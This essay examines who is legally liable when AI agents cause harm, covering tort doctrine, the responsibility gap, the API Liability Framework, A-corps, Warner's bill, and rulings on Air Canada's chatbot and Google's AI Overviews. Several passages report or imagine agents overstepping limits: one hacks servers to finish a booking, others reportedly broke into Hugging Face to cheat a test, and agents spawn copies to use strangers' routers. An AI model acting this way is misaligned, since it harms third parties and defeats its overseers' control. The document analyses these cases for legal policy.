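# Making a Human Legally Liable for What an AI Agent Does, and Why Accountability Action by Action Does Not Scale

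## What it means to make a human liable for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as sending messages, buying things, deleting files or running code, with little or no human direction between steps. Courts cannot punish an agent or make it pay damages, so when one causes harm, legislators and judges have to choose a person or company to hold liable. Many proposals for governing agents would hold a particular human responsible for each action (per-action accountability). Others would hold someone responsible for how they built, limited and supervised the agent, regardless of the particular action (system-level accountability). Both ideas are much older than AI, but agents add the problem of volume, because one agent, or a few thousand copies of it, can act far more often than any staff could check.

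Suppose a travel firm uses an AI agent to book flights for corporate clients. A clerk tells the agent to arrange flights to a conference for 300 of one client's employees, and it buys them all nonrefundable tickets for the wrong week. At $400 a ticket, the mistake costs $120,000.

Several people and companies might have to answer for that money. The clerk is the agent's user and may have worded the request badly. The travel firm is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and gives it access and goals (statutes often say "deployer"). The developer is the company that built the underlying model, which got the date wrong. The firm may also have recorded a manager, such as the head of bookings, as the person in charge of the agent. Real supply chains are longer. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development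 Authority (IMDA), also lists the companies that supply an agent's tools, the platform for building it and the finished product.

Lawyers have no fixed rule for who is liable, but they roughly expect it to depend on how closely a person directs the AI. When someone directs it closely, such as by using a chatbot to draft a contract, courts will probably hold the user liable for the errors, according to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led panel on English law chaired by a senior judge, takes the view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, as reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The booking agent is hard to place between these two cases because the clerk wrote one sentence and the agent did the rest.

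### Why nobody can sue the agent

In most legal systems, only a legal person can owe a duty, face a lawsuit or pay damages, as Solicitors Journal explains. Humans and companies are legal persons, but an AI agent is not, so liability for what it does has to go "upstream" to a legal person. Lawyers call this step attribution, which means that a court treats what a system did as the act of a person or company.

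For contracts, attribution is fairly easy. In the 1971 English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a driver dealt only with an automatic machine but still had a contract with the car park's operator. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent's order likewise binds the deployer if the agent is the deployer's instrument and acts within its scope. So the airline can probably keep its fares.

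*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, suggests that the travel firm would find it hard to plead that the purchase was an obvious mistake. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange wanted to undo the trades. The doctrine it relied on applies only if the other side knew of the mistake. Because the other side was a program, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when writing it, and found no knowledge of such a mistake. One judge dissented and would have asked whether any reasonable trader could have believed the price was not an error. Those programs followed fixed rules, and IMDA's working group of lawyers left open whether the majority's test can work for agents that make choices no programmer considered.

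Legislators could change all this by making AI agents legal persons, as they did for companies. Mackey, in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, sets out the attraction: the victim would always have somebody to sue, and developers could take risks without facing ruin. But an AI cannot go to jail, and any damages would still come out of the pocket of an owner or an insurer. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank adds an economic objection, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI persons would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split its business among a great many of them, each with very little capital. The travel firm could run every client's bookings through a separate AI person with $50 to its name, and the client would then win a judgment for $120,000 against an entity that holds $50. (Lawyers call such a defendant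 judgment-proof.)

American states are mostly moving to rule out legal personhood for AI. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, which argues against AI personhood, count at least four states that prohibit it, but they also report that Delaware is exploring a company-like entity that an AI agent would run alone. In Kentucky, legislator Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that an AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

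### The kinds of liability

Civil liability is a duty to compensate someone for a loss, and the injured party brings the case. Here the client would sue for its $120,000. Criminal liability means the state can prosecute and punish someone, which it would not do for booking the wrong week.

The client would start with the travel firm, because the two have a contract. It has no contract with the developer, and a contract generally gives rights only to the parties who made it. To sue the developer, the client would need a claim such as negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Showing that the duty exists may be the hard part. IMDA's group doubted that a company supplying agents to the public has a close enough relationship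 with every stranger an agent might harm, because it would then owe a duty to everyone. The client would have an easier case against the travel firm, which let an agent buy 300 non-refundable seats with no spending limit and no confirmation step. A court could well call that careless.

Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so the firm pays even if it tested the agent, capped the agent's spending and did everything else a careful firm would do.

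Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, liable for a wrong done by another acting on its behalf. If the clerk had negligently typed the wrong week, the firm would be liable, however well it had chosen and trained the clerk. Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine fits AI agents. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), the UK taskforce's non-binding statement, rules out vicarious liability for an AI's own acts, according to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The reason given is that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* instead applies a test of control over how the work is done, which a deployer that can configure, constrain and shut down its agent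 probably passes. The English reasoning seems harder to get around, because vicarious liability depends on the wrongdoer's own liability and an AI agent has none.

Some duties are "non-delegable", such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to the taskforce, whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI causes the harm that the duty exists to prevent, even if the decision to use the AI was not negligent.

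Most crimes also require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Suppose the travel firm's card had failed and the agent had paid with another client's stored card. A clerk who did that knowingly might be guilty of fraud. But Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI has no legal personhood, no capacity to act and no guilty mind, and the clerk who used the agent only asked it for some flights. A prosecutor would have to find a human who intended the misuse, or who saw the risk and went ahead anyway.

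### Four things that "a human is responsible" can mean

People who want "a human responsible" for every AI agent may have quite different things in mind.

People who want a human to be liable for an AI agent may want a named person in charge, such as the head of bookings, so that a regulator or an angry client knows whom to call. The API Liability proposal would require something similar by legally tying an agent's actions to a named employee. Naming someone does little to settle who pays for any harm. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority tells banks that their boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions", but Solicitors Journal, which quotes the guidance, warns that accountability to a regulator does not necessarily determine who is liable in court.

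Or they may want someone to pay. The travel firm or its insurer can pay the $120,000 even if no one did anything wrong. Mackey proposes requiring those who deploy high-risk systems to carry insurance or contribute to a common fund, which would compensate victims without a finding of fault, much as New Zealand does for accidents.

Blame is different, because blaming someone means saying that they should have acted otherwise, for example that the clerk should have written the date in full or that the head of bookings should have set a limit. In court, the person blamed is often the one who pays, but an AI's involvement can change that. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, works through a case in which jurors assign 40 percent of the fault to the company that deployed an AI, 35 percent to the user, 10 percent to the victim and 15 percent to the AI. Somebody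 else has to bear the AI's share. If the deployer takes all of it, the deployer's share rises to 55 percent. If jurors instead divide it among the other parties in proportion to their fault, the victim's share rises from 10 percent to about 12, and the victim receives less compensation because of something the AI did.

Finally, they may mean that a human reviewed the 300 bookings before the agent paid and could have stopped the payment, which is the only one of the four meanings that would have saved the money.

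The four also differ in how much labour they take as the work grows. The firm can write one manager's name against three million bookings as easily as against three hundred, but reading three million takes ten thousand times the labour. Blame takes labour too, since someone must work out afterwards what happened. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports an example from Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in which an agent spreads a task over thousands of subagents and no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterwards. Lawyers' court filings, foreclosure papers signed in bulk, coding agents, driverless cars and automated trading have all tested some of the four at high volume, and those cases show which of them still work.

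### The responsibility gap

Philosophers raised a version of this worry well before language models existed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that it is just to hold a person responsible for something only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle because the maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which can be implicit. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

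This arrangement does not work for machines that learn while they operate. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, badly damaging a business deal. No operator told it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the elevator had been changing its own settings since installation. Nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that the traditional concepts cannot close.

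Krook applies the argument to AI agents. The developer cannot foresee what an agent will do for each user. The user writes the prompt but cannot foresee it either, because the agent may depart from its instructions through error, through misalignment or because a third party has inserted other instructions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) connects this gap in responsibility to scale, warning that rapid deployment could bring "a flood of activity without any responsible entity behind it".

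Lawyers reply that the law has never required control over each individual act. IMDA's paper distinguishes between foreseeing that harm will occur, what type of harm it will be, and how it will come about. Negligence generally requires the first two but not the third. A company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent might lose people money. Likewise, wasted fares are a foreseeable type of loss from a booking agent, however it came to book the wrong week. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that after so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer cannot use it as an excuse. They are promoting a registry scheme for agents, but the rule about the type of harm is ordinary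 tort law and does not depend on that scheme.

Other doctrines require even less control. Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, people who bring something dangerous onto their land may have to pay if it escapes, even if they were careful. The keeper of a wild animal is in a similar position. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues want to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs, with owners liable for harm they did not choose. Making control the test would also create a practical problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that if liability depended on how much control operators exercised, they could escape it by not controlling their agents at all.

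The reply does not cover every case, and IMDA's group built a hypothetical one to find its limits. Alice tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight, and has instructed it to check with her before any high-impact action. The agent needs a document of hers, but the company that hosts it is down for maintenance. Alice is asleep and the class is filling up, so the agent hacks into the host's servers and exposes the data of other customers, some of whom then lose money to identity thieves. The group accepted that Alice, the agent's supplier and the model's developer might all have taken reasonable care. Hacking is also arguably not a type of harm that anyone expects from an assistant that books classes (though that may be harder to maintain since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test). If so,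 negligence law leaves the loss with the victims. Strict liability would shift the loss away from them, but several members objected that companies would then face open-ended risk, and that careful companies would be as liable as careless ones.

Much of the dispute arises because Matthias, in his first footnote, decides to treat moral responsibility and legal liability together. The lawyers' reply separates them and mostly offers compensation. Matthias does not object to that, since he observes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. He objects that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and a strict liability rule does not answer that objection. Strict liability also helps little with crimes that require a guilty mind, where the responsibility gap remains widest. Krook would close it partly by making users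 strictly liable for crimes that arise from commonly known risks of agents. That would mean convicting people who intended no crime, which is close to what Matthias objected to.

Matthias considers having a human check everything a machine does and take responsibility for it, which he calls the trivial solution. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He objects that if every machine could have its own human expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He also gives cases in which supervision fails because the machine is too fast or handles too many variables, such as the controller for sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. IMDA's group reached a milder version of this view in 2026, finding that meaningful human review gets harder to sustain as agents speed up. It suggested keeping human authorisation for the more significant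 decisions and only monitoring routine, low-risk tasks.

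## The proposal to put a named person behind every automated action

Proponents of the API Liability Framework, a policy proposal, argue in *Every Automated Action Needs an Accountable Human* that the law should attribute every automated action to "a specific human individual". That person would be responsible for the action but would not have to approve it in advance. The company running the system would designate the person and keep records that trace each action back to them.

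An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program asks another to do something. When a booking agent buys a ticket, it typically sends a request, known as a call, to the airline's API. Much of what agents do to the outside world passes through such calls, which makes them a convenient place to attach a name. (Some agents operate a web browser as a human would, and the rule would be harder to apply to them.)

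The proposal's website works through five cases under *Real-World Scenarios*. The simplest is *Autonomous Customer Support Agent*. Alice owns an online shop and lets an AI agent handle complaints and billing. Bob writes in about a late delivery, and the agent decides he is due a refund but charges his card $5,000 by mistake. Under the framework, Alice's company would have had to designate a Responsible Individual for billing, such as its head of customer success. Every call that issued a refund or a charge would carry a signed header naming that person. The company would keep the audit trail, and when Bob complained about the charge, anyone could trace it to that person.

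A digital signature is a code that software computes with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A computer can produce thousands of signatures in a second. The signature on Bob's $5,000 charge would prove that something used the key belonging to the head of customer success, but it would be no evidence that she had looked at the charge. This is consistent with the proposal, which relies on her fear of the consequences to make her design the system more carefully. Its proponents also expect developers to give up weak audit trails, private channels between agents and designs that make a system harder to interpret, because each would leave a named person answering for things they could not see.

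None of the five scenarios specifies whether the Responsible Individual would pay damages, face prosecution or lose a job, or whether they would still be liable after taking every reasonable precaution. The strength and fairness of the incentive depend mostly on those details.

### Why the trader sets limits and the engineer asks for approval

In *Trading and Procurement Agents*, Alice heads trading at a mid-sized financial firm. Her agent trades too fast for anyone to approve its orders. During a volatile period it starts placing and cancelling large orders to find out how much other traders are willing to buy or sell, which comes close to market manipulation. The price of a thinly traded security swings suddenly and an investigation follows. Alice's firm has made money at the expense of other people in the market, and no human chose the strategy.

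Under the framework, the firm would designate someone, such as Alice, and each order would carry an authorisation tied to her. Nobody would approve individual trades, but she would be accountable for "the system's behavior in aggregate" and for specific actions that caused harm. The proponents predict that she would respond by restricting which strategies the agent could use, setting monitoring thresholds and installing kill switches.

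In *Infrastructure Management Agents*, Alice is the head of infrastructure at a large enterprise, where an agent can set up servers, install updates and change network rules without human approval. One evening the agent misreads unusual traffic and rewrites the firewall rules across the company's live systems, exposing customer data and taking several services offline. The Responsible Individual here might be the director of infrastructure or the chief information security officer. The prediction is that this person would only let the agent recommend high-risk changes, which a human would then have to approve.

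The proposal deals with the volume of actions in two ways. The head of trading sets limits in advance and lets orders through unreviewed, while the director of infrastructure requires the human approval that the framework is supposed to do without. The shop also requires approval, since Bob or a clerk must click a confirmation button to complete any charge or refund. In *Multi-Agent Coordination Systems*, a logistics company could either send its critical decisions to a human or have its agents follow rules that a human had approved beforehand.

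Danger does not explain the difference, since a manipulated market can do as much damage as an open firewall. What seems to explain it is whether a human could keep up. Nobody can read orders at the speed of a trading agent, but a large company might make few enough risky firewall changes for an engineer to look at each one. That can change as a business grows. At thirty seconds per refund, a clerk can confirm 960 in an eight-hour day, which is plenty for Alice's shop and hopeless for a large retailer. The retailer would have to hire clerks in proportion to its refunds, let them click without reading, or do what the trading firm does. (The experience of programmers who approve the actions of coding agents suggests that many would click without reading.)

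The framework may also lead to too much approval in some places, because it attaches liability to actions. If the agent makes a bad firewall change, the director's name is on the call. If the change waits until morning for approval, there is no signed call to answer for, even though the unusual traffic may have been a real attack and the delay may have done more harm than a hasty change would have. A director who answers for bad changes but not for slow ones will probably require approval more often than customers would want. The head of trading has the opposite incentive, because a slow trading agent makes no money.

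The trading version seems better suited to high volumes, but it relies mostly on accountability for the system rather than for each action. The signature on each order helps investigators find Alice, but she can control the orders only by setting limits and checking that orders stay within them. Financial regulators already require such limits and make senior managers answerable for them.

### Finding the person behind an agent

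The right person is easy to find in Alice's shop, where one company runs one agent. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes a much messier case, set in 2030. A user taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the door, because the home network has been running through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The logs show that an agent calling itself a particular build of Claude authorised one of the routes. Nobody claims that agent, and the open-source agents shut down months ago.

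Arbel and colleagues call the problem of tying each of these actions to a human "thin" identity, and they compare it to the rules that make banks verify who their customers are. A court cannot consider whether someone was negligent until it knows whose agent did the harm. Anyone who uses agents risks being sued for what the agents do, so even an honest user would, other things being equal, prefer agents that are hard to trace. Hiding is also easy, since starting another copy of a model takes far less effort than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

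Tracing an action to a responsible person is most likely to fail where one company's agent hands work to another's. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, considers a case in which an agent from Company X passes a task to an agent from Company Y, which calls one from Company Z, and the interaction among the three causes harm. Several existing doctrines are hard to apply here. Product liability rules for manufacturers who assemble components assume that someone chose the components in advance, but in this case an agent chose them while it was running. An employer's liability depends on identifying the principal who authorised the act, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know that the other two were involved. Courts can divide fault among several wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each one contributed.

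Srinivasan would require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and the company that developed it. The log would need a common standard for identifying agents, because even a perfect record of an anonymous agent's actions can't be traced to anyone. She also wants legislators to decide how to divide liability when agents from different companies combine without a human choosing the combination. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer can show otherwise. Much of the technology exists, including protocols for communication between agents and a common format for tracing their actions, but there is no legal duty to use it.

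Logs of this kind record what an agent did better than why it did it. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns that nobody can yet produce a reliable account of an agent's reasons, and that bad outcomes in systems of many agents often cannot be traced to the agent responsible. The lack of a reliable account of reasons is a serious problem for proving fault, but it matters less for thin identity, because a court can follow the chain of authorisations to find out who was running an agent.

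When several agents are involved, the API Liability Framework designates one person for the whole system. This works in its logistics scenario because a single company deployed all four agents and could redesign how they communicate. The internet user in 2030 can't do that with agents supplied by other companies, and doesn't even have a list of them.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need more than a human to sue. They imagine a legal system in which a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and only Walmart can be liable. Walmart may have hired and supervised the employee with care, and it cannot watch everyone all the time. The employee could have chosen not to kill anyone, so the law needs some way to deter the employee directly. They argue that the law also needs a way to directly deter AI agents, which make countless decisions that no human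 reviews and sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them.

A penalty can deter an agent only if it falls on the agent that did the harm. This raises the problem of "thick" identity, which is how to sort AI systems into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals. There is no obvious way to do this. The seventeen copies of the assistant might be one agent or seventeen, and it is unclear whether an agent remains the same agent after its developer updates the model and its user changes the instructions. Copies can appear, split and vanish within a single task. Observers mostly have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, but two systems can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

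The proposal would create a new kind of legal person, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it came with a valid digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the master key and could issue limited tokens to other systems, so that one copy might inspect network settings while another could spend up to $100. A public registry would record the human owners and the public keys. A bank or shop dealing with an agent could then check, in a fraction of a second, which A-corp it acted for and whether it had authority for that transaction. Web browsers already make billions of similar checks every day to confirm that websites are genuine, so this part of the scheme could handle a very large number of actions.

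An A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that a subagent had exceeded its role. Whoever held the master key would have reason to give wide powers only to systems that shared its goals, since a careless choice could make the A-corp lose its money and, with it, the computing power that the manager needs to run. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to go broke. The survivors would act as coherent agents that avoid causing harm because they would have to pay for it, so nobody would need to decide in advance whether seventeen copies are one agent.

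This last step is much more speculative than the keys and tokens. It assumes that AI managers will protect their assets much as successful firms do. A judgment would do little to deter an agent that could achieve its goal before a court reached its bank account. Arbel and colleagues say they assume only that AI systems act as if they were pursuing goals, not that they have feelings or fear punishment. But the scheme works only if losing money would frustrate those goals.

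By default, an A-corp's owners could also lose no more than they had put in, a protection that the API Liability Framework would not give a Responsible Individual. This invites Zucca's objection about businesses that split themselves among many AI persons with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each A-corp would cost money, and that courts could make owners pay personally when an A-corp had inadequate capital. How far that reassures victims depends on how much capital the law requires, because a registration fee alone would not stop businesses from splitting themselves up. Arbel and colleagues are willing to give up limited liability altogether if experience shows that it works badly.

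### A federal registry of agent providers

A narrower scheme is pending in Congress. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act. It is mainly a competition and consumer protection bill. Large online platforms would have to let users appoint an outside AI agent to shop, manage accounts or post for them. The discussion draft, titled *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers.

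Before an agent could use a platform's interface, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The draft would allow the FTC to accept providers' own attestations, and would give it or an approved certification body up to 180 days to evaluate each one, so an agent could apparently operate for months before anyone checked it. The registry would not identify a person in charge of each action, though CyberScoop reported that people could use it to establish human ownership of agents. The draft defines a provider as any entity that operates or offers an agent, including a user who runs one for personal use, but most entries would presumably be companies.

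The draft would also require agents to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, exercise ordinary care, and keep real-time records that the user can ask to see. An agent could pass its authority to another company's system only with the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the second system would have the same duties. That would address Srinivasan's worry about handoffs that no human chose. If users had to approve every new subagent, the problem of volume might return, though the FTC could perhaps read "specific" more loosely.

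If the provider's agents showed a pattern of violations, the FTC could attribute it to the provider, remove the provider from the register and seek penalties. It would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. These duties mostly apply at the system level. A provider must take reasonable measures to keep its agents within the rules, and a single purchase that broke them would not count as a pattern.

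The bill gives much less help to the customer stuck with the unintended purchase. In its analysis of the bill, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how the customer, hotel, platform and provider should share the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something that nobody authorised. Existing rules on unauthorised payments are only partly analogous. The customer could learn from a registry exactly which company ran the agent and still have to pay for the purchase. The bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote.

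### Scapegoats, missing owners and surprises

A company that had to name somebody might name a junior employee. In the API Liability scenarios, the named person is usually a department head or company officer, but the general rule would also let a company name the developer who deployed a system or the operator who configured it. A junior engineer named on every call might have no power to delay a launch or pay for more testing. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes human operators of AI systems as "liability sponges" who absorb the blame when the system fails, which Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone. An essay on AIhub argues that calling these systems autonomous hides the work people do behind them while leaving those people exposed to liability.

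The natural reply is to require that the designated person have the authority to change the agent's limits and shut it down. The proposal needs this rule anyway, since personal liability can improve a design only if the liable person controls it. However, the chief information security officer of a large enterprise, who has the power to require better testing, probably knows less about a given firewall change than the engineer on duty. It makes more sense to hold such an officer responsible for the testing, the limits and the staffing than to treat the officer as the author of each change.

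Most senior employees could not afford to compensate the victims, either. If the firewall mistake exposed the data of a million customers, few security officers could pay each of them even $10. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes instead that whoever runs a model be liable for what it does. If Google ran Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware, Google would be liable for Kimi's actions. A company is more likely than an employee to have the money, and under this rule it could not shift the liability to an employee of its choosing. It could still name a manager who answers to the regulator. But the rule would also apply to individuals who run a model at home, many of whom could not pay much.

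An agent can also keep running after its owner dies. *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents* imagines a founder who tells an agent to act if she fails to signal for seven days that she is alive. A week after her death, the agent locks employees out, moves company funds into escrow and publishes confidential documents. The framework would require a living person, such as an executor or company officer, to be accountable when the agent acts. Without one, the system would have to enter a safe state and do nothing of consequence. The proponents compare this to a will, which a living executor has to carry out.

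This is a sensible answer for an owner who means to obey the law, but someone who wants an untraceable agent will not build in a safe state and may sign calls with a false name or a stolen key. The businesses that receive the calls would have to refuse any without a valid signature. Arbel and colleagues propose a duty of this kind for A-corps, possibly with joint liability for businesses that fail to check. They doubt that businesses would check enough without such a duty, because not asking who they are dealing with saves money and lets them plead ignorance later, and people who trade in illegal goods prefer not to know. Victims who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, have no chance to check.

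If an agent outlives its owner, there may be nobody left to name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner's death. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If no one appears to defend the claim, the court can have the ship sold to pay it. A court might similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The analogy is imperfect because an agent, unlike a ship, can copy itself to another location. Still, an agent that pays for its servers must have money somewhere and a company that hosts it, and a court can give orders to that company.

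The hardest objection is again the responsibility gap. The named person may be held liable for acts they could not have foreseen. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) and a policy brief from interface, a think tank, both describe unforeseen acts as a difficulty for existing liability law.

The proponents try to answer this with the logistics scenario. During a storm, the company's four agents put profitable retail orders ahead of medical supplies, and several hospitals receive critical deliveries late. No one programmed the agents to do this, and no single agent made an obvious mistake. The proponents would treat such behaviour as "a design risk to be managed", and that seems right here. Late deliveries are a harm that a logistics company should expect, and Alice could have written a rule that hospital orders go first.

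Other surprises can't be prevented with such a precaution. Had the agents broken into a rival's computers to find spare trucks, Alice might have had no reason to think of forbidding it. Arbel and colleagues argue that when it would have been impracticable for a human to prevent the harm, making that human liable deters nothing and may look unfair and "performative". The proposal could avoid this by making the Responsible Individual liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions. For some actions, the named person would then have done nothing wrong and owe nothing, and the victims would need to seek compensation elsewhere. If the Responsible Individual were liable regardless, a human would answer for every action, but only by acting as an insurer, which a company or an actual insurer can do much better than an employee.

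## Air Canada's chatbot and Google's AI summaries

The oldest way to hold someone liable for a machine is to treat what it does as the act of the organisation that runs it. A court that does this only has to know whose system it was, which is usually obvious when a customer used it on a company's website. The court doesn't need a Responsible Individual or signed calls.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could claim the reduction after flying, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong and contradicted a page that the chatbot linked to. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and then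 exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt won without a lawyer. The case has since become the standard example of a company being held responsible for its AI. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, used the phrase "separate legal entity" to describe what the airline's argument about its chatbot amounted to, but commentators, including Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*, often quote the phrase as the airline's own. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have excused it from liability for information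 from its human staff. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

Even with the chatbot's words treated as Air Canada's, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of these. His brief reasoning on carelessness was that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust its web page over its chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline provided no evidence of how the chatbot was built or tested. In effect, the wrong answer was enough to show carelessness,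 which comes close to strict liability. An airline that submitted good test records might have done better.

The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and lawyers have been cautious about this one. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

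The tribunal awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, according to the tribunal's own list of fares and taxes. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, but the decision gives their total as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36. It also gives the reduced price of the outbound flight as $10 more than its parts add up to.

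### Google's own words

Moffatt was a customer of the company that ran the chatbot, but an AI system can also harm people who never used it, by making false statements about them to others.

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", a search term that Google's autocomplete suggested. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary that appears with the search results, began its answer with "yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring people into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid being traced, and advised readers on how to resist the publisher's bills. The system had mixed up the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the first source cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

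The publisher's lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used, and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. In the meantime, according to the publisher, a new search had produced much the same text.

On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court granted the publisher and its subsidiary an interim injunction (LG München I, 2026). German law allows a victim to demand that a "disturber" (*Störer*) stop an interference, whether or not the disturber was at fault. German courts have generally required search engines to act only once someone points out an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web in advance. Google asked for the same treatment. The court refused because the overview had answered the question in its own words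 and structure, and had included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court treated the statements as Google's because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

Google also argued that users could follow the links to check the summary, and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it helped Google's case. German courts already hold newspapers liable for false front-page headlines even if the article inside corrects them, since many people read only the headline. The AI summary could also be read on its own, and it gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It also rejected the argument that liability would make AI search impossible, because Google had offered no evidence for this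 and people can search the web well without AI summaries.

The injunction forbids Google to repeat eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. For each violation, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detain members of Google's management for up to six months. The publisher did not ask for damages. Google said in June that it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

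Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court took a different view. In LG Berlin II (2026), part of a perfume and cosmetics group brought trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents, and the court rejected them. It saw the AI answers as merely a "new search result format", as The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* translates the phrase. The court reasoned that users understand that a summary draws on other people's websites, and that the search engine only provides the technical framework.

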